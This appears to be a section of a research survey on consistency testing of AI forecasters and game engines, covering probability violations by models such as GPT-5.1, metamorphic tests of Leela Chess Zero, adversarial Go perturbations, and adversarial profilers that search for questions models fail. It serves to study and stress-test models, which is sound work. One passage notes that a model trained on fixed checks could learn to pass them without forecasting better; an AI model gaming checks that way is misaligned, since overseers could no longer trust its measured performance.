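Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 a group of linked questions, with the initial forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and asked it to revise one forecast at a time. Violations fell by only 18% for negations and partitions combined, and by 2% for nested chains. They disappeared when GPT-5.1 revised the whole group at once with the rules written out.

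The evidence on reasoning is less direct because Filbry and colleagues switched reasoning on and off only in a different task, in which models updated probabilities after seeing evidence. In one example, Gemma 4 had to use figures in the prompt to decide which of four fictional proteins had produced a measurement. The correct probabilities for the two plausible proteins were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and got both exactly right with reasoning.

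Reasoning therefore helps a model calculate when the prompt contains all the numbers it needs, but it doesn't give the model access to its answers from other conversations. Matta and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning made a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answer was correct, but didn't make that confidence coherent.

### GPT-5.1 with web search

Yuan and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on real-world forecasting questions. Their forecaster used GPT-5.1 and searched the web for articles published before each question's release. It answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and their linked questions, each in a separate run.

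The reported mean squared error is 0.047 for negations and 0.224 for partitions. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 22 and 47 percentage points. The results differ a lot between questions from prediction markets and questions from datasets, such as share prices or economic statistics.

| | Market questions (243) | Dataset questions (1,344) | Average of the two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
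| Negation: typical gap from 100% | 28 points | 13 points | 22 points |
| Partition: typical gap from 100% | 35 points | 57 points | 47 points |
| Nested chain: average violation per step | 2.0 points | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |

The last column weights the two sources equally before taking the square root, although the dataset supplied more than five times as many questions as the other source. If every question counted equally, the typical negation gap would be about 16 points instead of 22.

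These typical gaps give extra weight to large errors, so the 28 points for market negations could mean that most pairs missed by about that much, or that about 8% missed by 100 points and the rest were perfect. A forecaster could miss by 100 points if it overlooked the word "not" and gave almost the same extreme probability twice. A faulty negation could have the same effect, and Yuan and colleagues' audit was too small to rule out faults in a few percent of the market negations.

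The larger errors on partitions are harder to explain by chance than the errors on negations. If the errors were pure noise, averaging ten runs would be expected to cut the squared error by 90%. When the researchers did this, the squared error fell by 76% for negations and 21% for partitions, so randomness accounted for about 85% of it on negations and about 24% on partitions. After averaging, the typical gap was 11 points for negations and 42 for partitions.

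A steady bias that adds up over several possibilities, like Jev's, would produce this pattern. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the totals were usually above or below 100%, so their results can't confirm this explanation. Such a bias also wouldn't explain why partitions were so much worse for dataset questions. The forecaster may handle a question about a narrow range of values badly when it can't see the neighbouring ranges.

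The nested-chain figures look small partly because they use a different measure. A step in the right order counts as zero, however inaccurate the forecasts are, and the researchers average the errors across all steps without squaring them. An average of 1.9 points per step could come from a 19-point reversal at one step in ten.

### Which relations still cause trouble

Newer models come closer to satisfying negation than any other relation. GPT-5 reportedly satisfies it almost perfectly, and recent reasoning models usually do so when shown both questions. In separate runs with web search, GPT-5.1 still made large errors, but most of them were random.

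Nested thresholds are also fairly easy for models when they are given the whole chain at once. When the thresholds are split across separate conversations, even recent models sometimes get the order badly wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Filbry and colleagues used chains of six thresholds, which contain 15 pairs that could be in the wrong order, so a chain is more likely to fail than a single pair.

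Matta and colleagues tested nine further models and found that larger ones were still sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but less so than smaller ones. Model size had no clear relationship with most of the study's other measures.

The models still fail most clearly on partitions, where the probabilities should total 100%. GPT-5.1's totals were often far from 100%, and Jev's exceeded 100% for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen3.8-27B's totals, calculated from its word probabilities, averaged 71%. Dividing every forecast by the same number therefore wouldn't correct all the models.

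Recent evidence about conditional forecasts is much scarcer. None of the 2026 forecasting tests described here repeated the Bayes' rule check that GPT-4 failed so often in 2023. Gemma 4's success with the proteins shows that a newer model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a prompt, but not that the probabilities it gives separately for a candidate winning an election, winning the popular vote, and each given the other would satisfy the rule.

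### Why the rates don't form a trend

It is tempting to arrange the negation results by date and look for progress.

| Test | Model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Pairs with a gap above 20 points | 10.9% |
| Paleka and colleagues, 2024 | o1-mini | Pairs with an arbitrage score of at least 0.01 | 58% |
| Li and colleagues, September 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | Pairs with a gap above 10 points | 11.9% |
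| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.1 with web search | Typical gap | 22 points |

The results in the table were measured differently, so they don't show that models became much worse between 2023 and 2024 and then recovered. The limit for o1-mini was at most half as wide as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's forecasts were medians of several answers, which removes some of the noise. The GPT-5.1 result isn't a failure rate, and converting it into one would require the individual forecasts.

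The choice of questions affects the result as much as the scoring does. Li and colleagues measured an average negation gap of 6.4 points for Jev, but they list other tests in which it was 1.6 points for sorting texts by topic and 4.5 points for a set of 48 judging tasks. The gap for the same model and relation thus varied fourfold with the material, which is more than many differences between models.

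Measuring progress would require giving the same bundles to old and new models, with the same prompt, number of repeats and scoring rule. This gets harder with time because companies withdraw old models. Paleka and colleagues wanted to include the forecasters that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024, but couldn't because providers had shut off access to the underlying models. If testers publish every individual forecast, others can at least rescore the old answers and put the same questions to newer models.

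## Searching for violations by optimization

The tests so far chose their questions without using the forecaster's earlier answers. This works for a forecaster that fails half of its bundles, but it wastes nearly all of the effort when failures are rare. Chess engines are convenient for studying this problem because they play better than any person, a computer can generate as many positions as needed, and the rules of chess give exact relations between positions.

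### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. It gives each position a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. This number is a forecast of the result under best play, so a tester can check it much like a probability.

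By default, Leela evaluated 400 positions, or "nodes", in each search. A chess player who commented on the researchers' post doubted that Leela could play at a superhuman level with such a short search, but withdrew the objection after talking to one of the researchers. Fluri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3,000 rating points for an earlier version of Leela with only 100 nodes, and no person has reached 2,900.

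They tested four rules:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the expected result. Leela scores each position for the player to move, so the two evaluations should be equal with opposite signs.
- Board symmetries: without pawns or castling, no direction on the board is special. Three rotations and four reflections should all leave the evaluation unchanged.
- Mirrored positions: if White and Black swap set-ups and the other player is to move, the evaluation should stay the same. This works for any position.
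- Recommended moves: after Leela's own preferred move, the evaluation should be nearly the same with the opposite sign.

All four rules compare evaluations, not the engine's chosen moves. Move choice is a poor test because a tiny change in evaluation can switch an engine between two equally good moves, and two engines that evaluate a position very differently can still pick the same move.

For three of the rules, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the symmetries they generated 200,000 random boards with the same four pieces on each side. They scored each board by the largest gap across the seven symmetries.

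| Rule | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Leela rarely made errors that large, but a few were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force a win.

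The table doesn't rank the rules by difficulty, because the symmetry test used artificial boards and gave each one seven chances to fail, while the other tests used real games and a single comparison. Mirroring may also be an easy rule for Leela in particular, because the engine already scores every position from the perspective of the player to move.

Results from Stockfish, another leading engine, support that explanation. Fluri and colleagues set its search so that it played about as well as Leela, and the version with a neural network had gaps above 0.05 on 25.0% of mirrored positions, compared with 0.4% for Leela. On board symmetries, it had fewer gaps above 0.05 than Leela (7.5%) but more above 0.75 (0.8%). The large gaps are partly an artefact, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is big enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate.

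In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues question whether such gaps are faults. They repeated an earlier study of Stockfish that had used many random positions and a very short search, and got the same inconsistencies. Violations were much rarer with positions from real games and longer searches. They traced most of the remaining gaps to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, so a search that stops early can reach a different answer. They consider this behavior a feature of the engine rather than a bug.

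For a programmer that may be right, since there is no faulty line of code to repair, but a player who relies on the evaluation can still be misled. In one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, but put the same side ahead by 2.17 pawns when the board was mirrored. At least one of those evaluations is badly off, whatever the cause. The stronger lesson from the replication is that yields from artificial positions can be a poor guide to how an engine behaves in real games.

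### Evolving the boards

About 0.02% of random boards show a gap above 0.75, so a tester has to evaluate about 5,000 of them, each in several orientations, to find one. Fluri and colleagues therefore tried an evolutionary algorithm, which uses the results from one set of boards to choose the next set. It needs only the engine's evaluations, so it would also work on a model available only through a paid service.

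1. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random boards without pawns.
2. Leela evaluates each board and the same board rotated by 180°. The gap between the two evaluations is the board's fitness.
3. Selection favours the boards with the largest gaps as parents of the next generation.
4. Crossover combines two parents into a new board that has features of both.
5. Mutation makes random changes, such as moving a piece to another square, so that the search can reach boards that no combination of parents would give.
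6. Leela evaluates the new boards, and the cycle repeats for 20 generations.

The search covered 50,000 positions in all. The table compares it with random search on a stronger setting of Leela, with 1,600 nodes.

| Size of gap | Random search | Evolutionary search | Boards per 50,000 at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 7,500 and 4,450 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 5 and 45 |

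The evolutionary search found nine times as many severe failures as the random sample, but fewer small ones. Fluri and colleagues repeated the search to see whether luck had played a part, and the counts varied only a little. One repeat found a gap above 1, which is the difference between a draw and a certain win. No gap in the random sample was as large.

The factor of nine is still rough because five boards is a small number, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained two or eleven. In their post about the work, Fluri and colleagues gave a much larger advantage, 0.4% against 0.01%, a factor of 40.

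The comparison may also not be like for like. The evolutionary search scored each board on one rotation, whereas the main random experiment took the largest gap from seven symmetries, and the paper doesn't state which method produced the random baseline. The baseline's 15.0% looks like a continuation of the 20.2% that Leela had with 400 nodes, which suggests that it used all seven symmetries.

If so, the comparison favoured random search. A board whose largest gap exceeds 0.05 must exceed it on at least one of the seven symmetries, so the rate for an average single symmetry could be anywhere from 2.1% (a seventh of 15.0%) to 15.0%. That would explain why, at the low threshold, a search designed to enlarge gaps did worse than random search. By the same reasoning, the designed search's advantage over random search for gaps above 0.75 could be anywhere from nine to about 60 times. Scoring both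 sets of boards on the same rotation would remove this uncertainty with little extra work.

The other doubt is that the published rates count related boards separately. In an evolving population, a child may differ from its parent by one piece on one square. If both have a gap above 0.75, they probably fail for the same reason. The 45 severe failures could therefore reflect 45 separate weaknesses or only a handful. Random boards don't have this problem because they rarely resemble each other.

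A tester could group boards that have most of their pieces on the same squares, and report both the number of groups and the number of boards. Starting many small populations from different random boards would also help, since failures found in separate populations are more likely to be independent. This matters less if the tester only wants to know how bad the worst failure is, because one board is enough to show that.

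### An earlier search in Go

A search can also stay close to real games. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that did not change who was winning. They searched for additions that made a strong Go program misjudge the position or play a losing move.

Go has no simple symmetry that guarantees a stone is meaningless, so the test relied on the program KataGo, running a long search. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it instead of passing changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1. The stone also had to lie inside territory that one player already controlled, where a person can usually tell that it doesn't matter.

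The examiner is slow, and each game offered about 600,000 altered positions. Most of the time saving came from a short piece of algebra. Let V be the examiner's estimate for the original position, V′ its estimate for the altered one, and v′ the tested program's estimate for the altered one. To count as a failure, an altered position must satisfy

|v′ − V′| ≥ 0.5 and |V − V′| ≤ 0.1.

Together these imply |v′ − V| ≥ 0.4. The examiner has already computed V, and v′ takes one quick call to the tested program. If the two differ by less than 0.4, the search can skip the position without having the examiner compute V′. This removed more than 99% of the altered positions without losing any real failures. In a typical run against KataGo's neural network, the tested program evaluated about 45,000 positions and the examiner about 300. The method was usually more than 100 times faster than checking everything.

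In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the search found altered positions that caused errors in KataGo's estimate of the winning chances in 58% of games and in its choice of move in 68%. KataGo was simulating only 50 continuations per move. These percentages aren't comparable to Leela's, because a game counted as a success if any of its hundreds of thousands of altered positions caused an error, whereas Leela's percentages are shares of individual boards.

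Since the examiner was also a Go program, the stones that misled the program it was judging could mislead it too. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by making it consider the best move from the original position. They also asked three amateur players to look at 100 of the results. The players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases and agreed about the rest after discussion. They could see that every losing move was a mistake when KataGo or another program had played from its network alone, but could see this for only 70% of the moves when the program had also searched ahead.

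The researchers also found a cause by inspecting the failures. The networks relied too heavily on which move had come last, and adding a stone changed which move that was. Averaging the network's output over two orders of the same moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's choice of move from 84% to 58%. A random sample with one failure in thousands of positions would have given the researchers far fewer failures to inspect.

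For Fluri and colleagues' chess rules, a program can rotate a board exactly, so the relation holds however strange the board becomes. Their approach therefore works even when no stronger model exists to act as a judge, but it limits the search to relations that a program can guarantee.

### Paraphrased cases and longer criminal records

Legal texts have no exact equivalent of rotation, so Fluri and colleagues used paraphrase. Their first legal test used a model based on BERT, a small language model that predates ChatGPT. The model used the facts of a case to estimate whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated, and it was right on about 82% of test cases. They rewrote a single fact in each of 500 cases with GPT-3.5-turbo, checked the new wording by hand, and tested whether the model's decision changed.

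When they paraphrased a fact chosen at random, the decision changed only if the model's probability was already close to 50%. They then paraphrased the fact that contributed most to the decision, as measured by the model's attention weights. This flipped 50% of the decisions that had found no violation and 7% of those that had found one, so the model evidently leaned towards finding violations.

The researchers looked inside the model once and targeted its weakest point. They never used one result to choose the next test, so this isn't a search in the evolutionary sense. It was still enough to make a model that had seemed stable reverse half of its negative decisions. A tester who can see only the model's answers could partly approximate this method by deleting one fact at a time and noting which deletion changes the estimate most.

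The result depends on the paraphrases being faithful. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to keep the information identical, but in their own example of its output, one paraphrase changes a village to a town. That change probably has no legal weight. But a small change of meaning would matter most in the most heavily weighted fact, so a tester should check paraphrases of that fact more carefully than those of a randomly chosen one.

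In the other legal test, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail. They took 1,560 real suspects' records and wrote ten variants of each, five slightly worse and five slightly better, for example by adding a prior conviction or changing a felony to a misdemeanour. Everything else stayed the same. A worse record should never lead to a more lenient decision.

The search found violations for 78 suspects, or 5%. Only ten of these were outright reversals between "yes" and "no", and in three of those the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The rest were milder, because the model could also answer that it was undecided, and a move from "no" to "undecided" after an added crime counted as a violation.

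The 5% yield came from testing ten random variants of each suspect's record, any of which could have exposed a contradiction. Guided search would be easy here because a bail record in this test consists of a charge and a few counts of earlier offences, so a tester could try every small change to it instead of ten random ones. Forecasting questions have no such short list of possible changes, which is most of the reason they are hard to search.

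### Searching over forecasting questions

To adapt the evolutionary algorithm to forecasting, a tester can replace random mutation with a language model. For example, the tester might search for violations of the consequence relation, in which one event implies another.

1. The tester starts with a few hundred verified bundles and collects forecasts for them. One might ask whether Brazil's inflation in 2027 will exceed 6% and whether it will exceed 4%.
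2. The violation score ranks the bundles. The highest become parents, along with a few others chosen at random for variety.
3. A language model, the writer, reads the parents and the forecasts. It proposes changes, such as another country, a later date or a less familiar statistic, and combines elements from different parents.
4. The verifier checks the new bundles.
5. The forecaster answers the questions in the approved bundles, and the new scores decide the next parents.

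The writer has an advantage over random mutation if it can also read the forecaster's reasoning. If the forecaster estimated Brazilian inflation from the central bank's target in one answer and from last year's figure in the other, the writer can look for more quantities that could be estimated from two competing starting points.

The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle than in chess. A search of 50,000 bundles, with three questions per bundle and five answers per question, would take 750,000 answers. As with the Go filter, a tester could ask each question once, then collect the other four answers only for bundles with a large gap. If 5% of bundles pass that filter, the total falls to 180,000. Unlike the inequality in Go, this filter can miss real violations, because a single noisy answer may hide one.

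At the end of 2024, Paleka and colleagues suggested but did not build something similar, an adversarial agent that would write checks the forecaster was likely to fail. They were concerned that a model trained on a fixed set of checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. An adversary that keeps changing the checks would make this harder.

A few months later, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, built a working version for several kinds of test, including forecasting. Their question writer, called a profiler, is given questions that a model has already answered, along with the model's reasoning and which answers were wrong or inconsistent. It proposes a possible weakness, writes new questions to test for it, and keeps the ones the model fails. A judge model checks that the questions are correct, and the system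 compares their embeddings to check that they are varied. Another model then summarizes the failures in plain language.

For forecasting, they scored the questions with the conditional relation. The choice of profiler made a large difference to the average inconsistency score.

| Forecaster tested | Llama-3.1-70B as profiler | DeepSeek-R1 as profiler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |

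DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, found contradictions nearly twice as severe as the weaker model did. These figures compare two profilers, so they don't measure how much either gained from seeing the forecaster's earlier answers. Brown and colleagues measured that gain on other tasks. Access to the model's reasoning led to harder questions about law but generally didn't help the profiler write multiple-choice questions that exposed false beliefs.

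According to one of the summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, links quantum computing too closely with artificial general intelligence (AGI). A violation of the conditional relation can't establish this alone. Suppose the model gives 20% to a breakthrough in quantum computing, 60% to AGI given the breakthrough, and 4% to both. The forecast for both should be the product of the other two, 12%. The 60% may be too high, as the summary implies, or the 4% may be too low. A tester could learn more by also asking for the probability of AGI without the condition and seeing how much the condition raises it.

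Many questions written to expose one model also exposed others. Questions aimed at strong models generally transferred to weaker ones, as one would expect if the profiler had found real difficulties rather than quirks of a single system. In forecasting, o1-mini was an exception. Questions aimed at it were unusually easy, perhaps because it was a weak forecaster and easy questions were enough to make it fail.

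Not all of the more recent work uses adversarial search. In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues generated their questions from fixed relations, with a procedure that does not favour bundles on which the forecaster does badly. This suits their aim of correcting a forecaster's ordinary errors rather than finding its worst ones.

### How the search can drift towards bad questions

Unlike rotating a chess board, rewriting a question can produce an invalid test. Invalid tests are much more dangerous in optimization than in random testing, because optimization selects for large violations, and an invalid bundle often produces a larger violation than a valid one.

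Suppose a party holds a minority of seats in parliament, and the search has a sound negation bundle made up of "Will the party win a majority at the next election?" and "Will the party fail to win a majority at the next election?" The writer shortens the second question to "Will the party lose its majority at the next election?" The verifier passes it because winning and losing sound like opposites, but a party without a majority can't lose one. A sensible forecaster might answer 10% to the first question and 5% to the second.

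That pair scores about 1.31 on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric, more than a hundred times their threshold for a violation. The search therefore ranks the faulty bundle above most genuine contradictions and uses it to generate new bundles. These contain questions about whether other small parties will lose majorities they don't have, and they score just as high.

Even a good verifier may not prevent this. Suppose it approves 1,000 bundles, of which 2% are faulty. The forecaster violates only 1% of the sound bundles but appears to violate 80% of the faulty ones.

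| Generation | Sound bundles | Apparent violations among them | Faulty bundles | Apparent violations among them | Share of violations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 980 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 62% |
| Second | 380 | 76 | 620 | 496 | 87% |

The second row assumes that children inherit their parents' faults, that the verifier approves them again, and that the sound children of real violations fail 20% of the time. The search raised the yield among sound bundles from 1% to 20%, but most of the violations it reports are false, and the problem gets worse with each generation. An error rate measured on randomly written bundles therefore doesn't apply to the output of a search.

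Brown and colleagues publish a question that shows how this could begin. The question is whether misinformation cases on social media will fall by more than 15% by 2030, according to the Pew Research Center, given that Facebook implements a fact-checking mechanism. Facebook had already run a fact-checking programme for years, so a forecaster may treat the condition as met in one question and as a new event in another. It is also unclear what counts as a case. The resulting forecasts could break the conditional relation even if the forecaster understands probability.

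The safest defence is to prevent the writer from changing the logical relation between the questions. The writer can propose a new country, statistic or date for the base question, and ordinary code can then build the linked question. For the Brazilian inflation bundle, code would change only the number in the title and criteria, so the higher threshold would always imply the lower one. This makes the search similar to the chess case, but it excludes the more interesting implications that only a language model could write.

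When the writer needs more freedom, the tester can keep a second verifier outside the search and never use its verdicts to choose parents. This verifier should be a different model with different instructions. If the two verifiers agree on 98% of the first generation but only 70% of the tenth, the search is probably exploiting the first verifier's errors. People should also read the highest-scoring bundle from each family of related questions before anyone reports a yield. Reading one bundle per family saves effort because descendants usually inherit their fault from a single ancestor.

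Randomness causes a similar problem, which the chess experiments avoided by making Leela almost deterministic. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly consistent on average, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of four points. The gap in a negation pair then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Among 1,000 pairs, the largest gap will be around 19 points by chance alone, and a search for the largest gaps will select these chance results. The tester should ask the selected questions again and score only the new answers.

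An adversarial search also narrows its subject matter over time. In one of Brown and colleagues' runs, questions on sports and on politics and economics became less common, while the share on technology and AI stayed high. The forecaster may have been weakest on technology and AI, or the profiler may have found contradictions there first and stayed because nothing pushed it toward other topics. Running a separate search on each topic, with equal budgets, would distinguish these explanations.

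## How the yield depends on effort and model strength

A tester may find more contradictions by testing more bundles, guiding the search better, or choosing a model that uses less computation per answer. With random search, testing more bundles uncovers more contradictions but leaves the yield unchanged. Better guidance raises the yield without changing the forecaster. Using more computation per answer changes the forecaster, and therefore how many contradictions there are to find.

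### Random tests and rare failures

The formula used earlier to audit the questions also applies to the forecasts. If a share p of bundles produces a violation, a tester needs about 3/p random bundles for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

| Failure rate | Bundles needed for a 95% chance of a find | Chance that 500 bundles show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 61% |
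| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |

Paleka and colleagues tested most of their forecasters on 500 bundles per relation. If all 500 had passed, that would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. A forecaster with that failure rate would still contradict itself about 6,000 times in a million bundles. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on only 50 bundles per relation because it was expensive. If all 50 had passed, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been 5.8%.

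Bounds on failure rates can be much tighter in chess. Fluri and colleagues found no gap above 0.75 in Leela's evaluations across 400,000 mirrored positions, so its rate of such failures is probably below 1 in 130,000. This bound applies only to middle-game positions like those in the sample.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes far more tests than finding one failure. An estimate based on k failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so getting within 20% of the true rate (two standard errors) requires about 100 failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means testing about a million bundles.

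The yield also depends on how large a guaranteed profit must be to count. In Andrews and Sarkar's test of GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit reached 0.1 points in 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, 0.5 points in 15, and one point in six. Each combination required 70 answers, so each find required about 150 answers at the lowest threshold and 1,170 at the highest.

### What guidance buys

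Fluri and colleagues ran their evolutionary search three times on Leela with 1,600 search nodes, breeding new chess boards from those with the largest gaps. Dividing 1 by each published yield gives the number of boards per find.

| Size of gap | Random search | Evolutionary search, three runs | Advantage of evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 7 | 11–12 | 0.6 times |
| Above 0.1 | 26 | 26–27 | None |
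| Above 0.25 | 250 | 80–110 | 2–3 times |
| Above 0.5 | 2,000 | 200–500 | 4–10 times |
| Above 0.75 | 10,000 | 500–1,250 | 8–20 times |

In the main run, finding a gap above 0.75 took about 1,100 boards. Guidance helped more with more severe failures. Random search is the better choice for a tester who only wants to know how often small inconsistencies occur, and it also gives an unbiased estimate.

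Counting boards may understate how much effort the evolutionary search saves, because it needed only two evaluations per board. If the random search tried all seven symmetries, it needed eight per board, so it used 80,000 evaluations for each severe inconsistency it found, compared with about 2,200 for the evolutionary search. The real difference is smaller if many of the evolved boards expose the same weakness.

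The number of boards needed per find also changes during a guided search. The first 1,000 boards are random, so they usually contain no gap above 0.75, and the algorithm has to work up from smaller gaps. Fluri and colleagues restarted with new random boards after at most 20 generations, until they had covered 50,000 boards. They published only the totals, which don't show whether 25,000 boards would have produced half as many finds or hardly any.

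### Giving the chess engine more search

Leela plays better when it evaluates more positions, or nodes, before choosing a move. Fluri and colleagues varied this number and measured how often the evaluation changed after Leela's recommended move.

| Search nodes | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
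| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes, an eightfold increase, cut failures by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and about 6.6 for gaps above 0.25. Fluri and colleagues report that the points lie almost on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This is the pattern of a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to n⁻ᵃ for n nodes. The exponent a is the logarithm of the drop in failures divided by the logarithm of the increase in nodes:

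- Above 0.05: a = ln(19.5 / 6.5) / ln 8 ≈ 0.53
- Above 0.1: a = ln(2.6 / 0.5) / ln 8 ≈ 0.79
- Above 0.25: a = ln(0.2 / 0.03) / ln 8 ≈ 0.91

These exponents are rough because this range has only four search lengths and the calculation uses just the first and last. For gaps above 0.05, the exponents for the three successive doublings are 0.61, 0.29 and 0.69. Rounding in the published percentages could put the exponent for gaps above 0.25 between 0.7 and 1.1. Gaps above 0.5 are too rare in the longer searches to fit an exponent.

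If the power law continued, cutting failures tenfold would take about 12 times as many nodes for gaps above 0.25 and nearly 80 times as many for gaps above 0.05. The computation the tester needs to find each failure would rise even faster than the engine's own computation. At 3,200 nodes, finding a gap above 0.25 takes 6.6 times as many positions as at 400, and each position takes eight times as much computation, so finding one takes about 53 times as much computation in total.

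The improvement also depends on the rule. Between 400 and 1,600 nodes, recommended-move gaps above 0.25 fell by a factor of 3.3, but gaps between rotated or reflected boards fell only from 0.6% to 0.4%, assuming that Fluri and colleagues scored both samples of boards the same way. A likely reason is that a longer search by Leela already examines the positions after the recommended move, so the two evaluations share more of their analysis, whereas it doesn't examine the rotated board.

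### More search or a better evaluation

Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by chess experts. They gave each version enough search to play about as well as Leela did with 400 nodes. The neural version needed 81,000 nodes and the rule-based version needed millions (4.1 million in one passage of the paper, 1.4 million in another). They then also tested the rule-based version with 81,000 nodes.

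| Gaps above 0.25 | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, 81,000 nodes | Handwritten, millions of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Mirrored positions | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Board symmetries | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |

With the handwritten evaluation, extra search reduced failures by a factor of about 3 on three of the consistency rules and 10 on the fourth, board symmetries. At the same search length, switching to the stronger neural evaluation reduced failures on forced moves and board symmetries but not on the other two rules. More search therefore helped more than a better evaluation on all four rules, although Fluri and colleagues call this only slight evidence.

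The engines in the first and last columns are about equally strong players, yet the neural version failed 1.6 to 3.4 times as often. So a tester can't predict an engine's yield from how often it wins.

### Extra computation for language models

With a language model, which has no node count, a user can put more compute into an answer by sampling it repeatedly and averaging. This removes only the random part of the error. If Yuan and colleagues had averaged 100 runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster instead of ten, about 16% of the original squared error for negations and 77% for partitions would have remained, assuming independent runs. The error levels off as runs are added, whereas Leela's failures were still falling at 3,200 nodes.

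*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) found no benefit from using more than eight samples. It used a panel of three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and randomly assigned the questions in each bundle to models. With 8, 16 and 32 samples, the average incoherence on negations was 0.143, 0.145 and 0.143. Incoherence on the other relations also hardly changed. If two models have stable but different opinions, taking more samples from each only measures their disagreement more precisely.

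Paleka and colleagues used the extra computation to forecast related questions. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini about an event and its negation, then replaces the two forecasts with the consistent pair that the arbitrage metric's trader would choose. It can repeat this on its own corrected forecasts, up to four levels deep. Each level doubles the number of forecasts, so one answer at the fourth level takes 16. With paraphrases as well as negations, each level triples the number, so one answer at that level takes 81. Violations fell with depth on the relations the system used, but not reliably on others. A tester who measured only negation would see consistency improve with more computation and might wrongly expect the same for other relations.

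None of these experiments gives a language-model equivalent of Leela's table, with one model answering the same bundles at many levels of reasoning effort.

### The largest of many noisy gaps

A forecaster that is consistent on average but noisy will produce some large gaps by chance, and the largest gap grows as the tester tries more bundles. The table shows the median size of this largest gap if each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap in a negation pair then has a standard deviation of about 0.071.

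| Negation pairs tested | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 |

With 1,000 pairs, the worst pair might be forecasts of 62% for both an event and its negation, which looks like a serious contradiction. About 157 pairs would also have gaps above 0.10. Statistical thresholds don't remove the problem, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten of 1,000 pairs by chance.

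If the tester asks the worst pair again and scores only the new answers, the gap will typically shrink from 0.24 to about 0.05. Averaging the old and new answers would keep some of the random error that got the pair selected.

Most forecasters have both real contradictions and noise. If the true gaps vary from pair to pair as much as the noise does, with both normally distributed around zero, then on average half of a selected gap is real. A selected gap of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.15 on retesting, which is still a contradiction.

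Retesting the worst pairs takes fewer answers than searching for them. Testing 1,000 negation pairs once takes 2,000 answers. Asking both questions in the worst 20 pairs ten more times takes another 400 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each average gap to 0.022.

### What the tests cost

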